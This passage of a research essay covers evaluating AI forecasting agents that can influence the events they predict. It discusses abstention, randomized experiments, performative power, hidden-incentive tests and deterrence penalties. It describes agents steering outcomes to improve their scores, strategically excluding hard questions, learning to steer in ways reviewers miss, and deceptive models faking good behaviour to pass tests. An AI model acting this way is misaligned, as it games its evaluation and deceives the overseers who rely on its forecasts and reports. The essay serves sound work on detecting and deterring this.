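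A fresh copy of the agent may be a good enough reference. Kanke's agents could search the literature and read the paper's code, but they did not forecast measurably better than a new instance of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. The developer should not train the copy on the replacement scores, because those scores are highest for forecasts of 0 and 1.

Forecasting platforms already score forecasters against one another. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, its Peer score adjusts for a question's difficulty by comparing each forecaster with everyone else who answered it, while its Baseline score compares everyone with the same fixed chance forecast. *FutureSim* scores competing agents against the mean of the others, but from the following day it also shows them the group's average forecast. Agents should not see the forecasts they will be compared with until they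 have answered. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model can copy a market's probabilities, which makes a comparison with that market circular.

Small details can undermine a scoring system. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proved that the rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by reporting a much higher probability than they believed.

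### Letting the model decline

Current models don't reliably respond to the payoff for excluding themselves, at least when it appears only in their instructions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told models that a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, so they should answer only if their chance of being right was above *t*. The main test covered 12 versions of small open models.

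The wording of the instructions affected how often the models abstained far more than the reward did. With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

Training may teach models to respond to the reward itself. Moon cites work in which models trained by reinforcement learning with an option to abstain can end up always abstaining. How a test scores silence can also change a ranking. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, normally fails an agent that withholds an action without telling the user. Giving full credit for such silence would raise one model, Kimi K2.5, by 24.1 percentage points on the main measure.

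### Measuring influence by withholding answers

Once the agent is running, the developer should log its actions and forecasts, and who received each forecast and when. The agent must not be able to edit the log. The log can show that the agent told a captain to slow down, but estimating whether the captain would have slowed down anyway requires an experiment.

If the port publishes the agent's forecasts, it could test whether they affect the queue by withholding them on randomly chosen days. Any difference in queues between those days and the rest, beyond chance, would come from publication. Comparing days with high and low forecasts would not show whether publication has an effect, because a good forecaster predicts long queues on days that would have had them anyway.

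Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study a similar test, which assigns yes-or-no predictions at random and compares the outcomes. If the event has probability *α*₀ in one group and *α*₁ in the other, they estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

*N* = 3.841 × [2(*α*₀ + *α*₁) − (*α*₀ + *α*₁)²] / [2(*α*₀ − *α*₁)²]

The constant 3.841 is the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If publication raises the chance of a long queue from 50% to 60%, the port needs about 190 days in each group, or just over a year in total. If it raises the chance only to 51%, the port needs about 19,200 days in each group, or 105 years in total. With these sample sizes, the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many days.

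Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects that are too small to detect with the available cases "regions of indistinguishability". They also tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion site that randomised where it displayed items. Position affected clicks in the men's data, but the effect was so small that the test detected it only 52.3% of the time with samples of 100,000.

A negative result can also mislead because effects may cancel out. If the forecast makes some captains hurry and others wait, the average queue may stay the same. The test also measures only the influence of publishing the forecast. To measure the effect of the agent's scheduling, the port would have to use its old scheduling software on random days.

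### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour through its algorithms. It is

*P* = max over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

Here *u* is a person or other participant, *z*(*u*) is that participant's current data, *z*_*f*(*u*) is what the data would be if the company took action *f*, and dist is the distance between the two sets of data. For the port, *u* could be a ship and the distance could be the change in its arrival time. If some alternative forecast would shift arrivals by an average of two hours, the developer's performative power is at least two hours.

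The definition uses the largest effect of any available action, so an experiment that tests only one action gives a lower bound on that effect. For example, withholding the forecast might have a small effect even if publishing a false one would have a large effect.

Outsiders can sometimes measure this power without the company's help. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results for more than 80 volunteers, and collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average. On searches where Google also showed advertisements or shopping boxes, the demotion and those elements together cut clicks by 66%.

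An auditor could use a similar extension to hide a chatbot's forecasts from randomly chosen volunteers, then compare what they do next with what the other volunteers do. That would measure the forecasts' effect on the volunteers, but probably not on an event that depends on millions of people.

### Small influences and many copies

Hardt and colleagues also proved that low performative power limits how much a company can gain by steering people instead of just predicting them. If an agent can change an event's probability by at most *δ*, it can improve its expected Brier score by at most *δ*. This bound follows from the formula for the Brier score and is not from their paper. A developer who will tolerate a gain of 0.001 could therefore keep any question on which the agent can change the probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

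But nobody could measure such a small influence for each question. By Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, detecting it on events with even odds would take about 1.9 million cases in each group. The developer therefore needs a threshold based on access, such as whether the agent can edit the record or whether anyone reads its forecasts. Experiments can then test whether influence really is small on average in the exempted classes.

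The threshold should apply to all copies of a model together. If each of a million copies raises the chance of a fuel shortage by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, together they raise it by 10 points, even though any one copy's log would look harmless. Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem by defining power as a property of the company rather than of a single run of its program.

Experiments on individual users may also miss the combined effect of many people acting on a forecast. A driver who doesn't see the forecast may still find the pumps empty because neighbours saw it and filled up. The developer could withhold the forecast from whole towns instead, but each town then counts as only one case. This approach doesn't work for a national election, because there is no comparable second country in which to withhold the forecast.

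Competing AI systems also complicate the measurement. In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two companies with interchangeable services can each have no performative power. Similarly, if two chatbots predict the same shortage, withholding either forecast may change little because drivers still see the other, even though withholding both would prevent the rush.

An experiment that measures the final event also captures indirect influence, such as when a forecast reaches readers through a newspaper or another AI system. The experiment needs repeating as models improve, because *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* predicts that models' social influence will grow as they approach the accuracy of the best human forecasters.

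So far, the evidence that models transmit their errors to human forecasters is weak. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of AI models and human forecasters across subjects. The correlation was 0.87 on questions from before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards, whereas widespread copying should have kept the biases similar. The mix of questions may also have changed, so the drop doesn't rule out copying. The high earlier correlation suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data. If so, a human crowd is a less independent reference forecaster than it appears.

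### Tests for hidden incentives

Measuring a system's influence shows what it can change, but not whether training has taught it to use that influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three stages. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, and a causal diagram can detect only this stage. The incentive is revealed if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough time and capacity, and pursued if the system behaves that way.

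They built simple tests for the other two. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying in the next round and becomes easier to predict. A model fails the test if it accepts a worse score now to make later rounds easier.

Ordinary training almost always passed the test, but population-based training often failed it. This method trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Larger groups and more frequent replacement led to more failures. Keeping the most accurate of several finished models selects among models in a similar way, so an auditor should test that step as well as the training algorithm.

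Another test rewards an agent for having cooperated in the previous round, but not cooperating always earns more reward in the current round. Agents trained only on their immediate reward should not cooperate. But Q-learning, which has no such replacement step, cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so the algorithm credits the current choice with the reward from the earlier one.

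Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping, which rotates models between separate copies of the environment. In the port example, a model that made one port's queue predictable would move to another port before it could benefit. Swapping reduced failures to near normal levels in most of the simple tests, but it didn't work in a simulated news recommender. It also wouldn't help if every port used the same model and the developer judged that model by its total score.

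*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems (2022)* describes a check that can be done before release. The method uses past data to train a model of how users' preferences change, then predicts how a new recommender would change them. The designer defines a range of "safe shifts", such as those that would happen without the recommender. The method worked in simulations, but its predictions depend on the accuracy of the user model.

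### Telling the model its prediction will be acted on

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that needs only a conversation. The tester tells a language model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that acts to make its predictions come true may favour simple experiments with obvious results. The tester then repeats the question but tells the model that people will ignore its answer.

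A difference between the two conditions could have an innocent explanation, since a helpful model may suggest simpler experiments when it expects people to carry them out. The tester could reduce this problem by offering two experiments of equal cost and value, one with a predictable result and one with an uncertain one. If the model chose the predictable one 50% of the time when people would ignore its choice and 60% when they would act on it, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives a sample size of 190 cases per group, the same as for the port, although each case here is a short conversation instead of a day.

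Hubinger and colleagues intend the test for models that have never trained on such questions, because training could teach the expected answer without removing the underlying tendency. They warn that a deceptive model could fake good behaviour, so passing doesn't prove a model is safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* similarly warns that a system's stated outputs may not reveal goal-directed behaviour that its designers never specified.

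### Penalties for steering

Because a register will miss some conflicts, a developer may also want to penalise any steering it discovers later. Pushing an even-odds event to 95% raises the expected Brier score by 0.2025. Suppose the developer catches this with probability *d*, cancels the gain and subtracts a penalty *F*. The agent's expected gain is then (1 − *d*) × 0.2025 − *d* × *F*, so steering stops paying only if

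*F* > 0.2025 × (1 − *d*)/*d*

This calculation is also original. If the developer catches half of all cases, the penalty must exceed 0.2025. If it catches one in ten, the penalty must exceed about 1.82, which is more than the whole range of the Brier score. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 20. If the harshest available penalty is to replace the agent's score with −1, which is 0.75 below what an honest forecaster expects, the developer must catch more than 21% of cases.

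A developer could subtract 20 points, but larger penalties make honest agents lose more points to false alarms. With a penalty of 1.82 points and a 2% rate of false alarms, an honest agent would lose an average of 0.036 points per question. It would also learn to avoid whatever sets off the alarm. If unusually accurate forecasts set it off, much as Kalshi's surveillance flagged a trader's near-perfect record, training would teach the agent to forecast less accurately.

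The developer also has to know *d*. It can estimate *d* by having staff make a copy of the agent steer 50 events in a simulation, then counting how many the reviewers catch. The estimate may be too high for an agent in training, which can learn to steer in ways the reviewers miss.

Exclusion makes deterrence much easier. If the register removes every question on which the agent has more than one percentage point of influence, the agent can gain at most 0.01 on any remaining question. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, a penalty of just over 0.09 is then enough to deter it.

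The developer should wait for the review before training the model on a score. If reviewers discover on Monday that the agent delayed two ships to shorten Friday's queue, changing the score won't undo training that has already used it, and the developer should go back to a version saved before that training. Reviewers should judge the agent's actions without seeing its score. Otherwise they may treat accurate forecasts as suspicious and exclude them.

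### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor who sees only the final scores can't tell whether the developer excluded the right questions. The table lists the records that would help.

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The register and the date of every change | Whether the classes existed before anyone drew the questions |
| Every question drawn, including excluded ones | Whether staff applied the classes consistently |
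| Tool permissions, accounts and customers | Whether staff missed a conflict |
| Actions, forecasts and who received them | Whether the agent could have affected the event, the record or the judge |
| Sealed reference forecasts | Whether the excluded questions were unusually hard |
| Results of experiments and incentive tests | Whether the exempted classes really have little influence |
| Training code and the reasons for choosing each version | Whether excluded scores still affected the model |

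The developer could rewrite these records before the audit. To make changes detectable, it can give an outsider a hash of each file (a short code that changes if the file changes) before drawing the questions. Moon hashed the study's main hypotheses and tests before the main run, but describes the record as self-attested. An outside timestamp shows that the plan existed before grading, but not when the earlier steps took place.

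The developer should publish how many questions each conflict class removed and how hard those questions were. Moon recommends reporting both how often models abstain and which questions they answer. Suppose two agents each average −0.12 after exclusions, but one excluded 5% of its questions and the other excluded 40%. If the reference forecasts imply an average of −0.20 on the second agent's excluded questions and −0.12 on the rest, the exclusions removed its harder questions. That alone doesn't prove strategic recusal, since events that people can influence may simply be harder to predict. It would be more suspicious if the exclusion rate rose after the agent became able to request new tools.

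Losing some data is usually tolerable. Excluding a fifth of the questions widens the margin of error on the average score by only about 12%, if the remaining questions are equally variable. The bigger problem is that the developer learns nothing about the agent's forecasts on the excluded subjects, which may matter most to its users. The port's managers, for example, probably care more about Friday's queue than about Friday's rain.

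The developer could recover some of that information by running a copy of the agent that doesn't control the ships and whose forecasts nobody reads. Training the copy on its own forecasts wouldn't directly reward the original's scheduling decisions. But the developer shouldn't use the copy's score to choose between versions of the model, since that would favour versions that make the queues more predictable.
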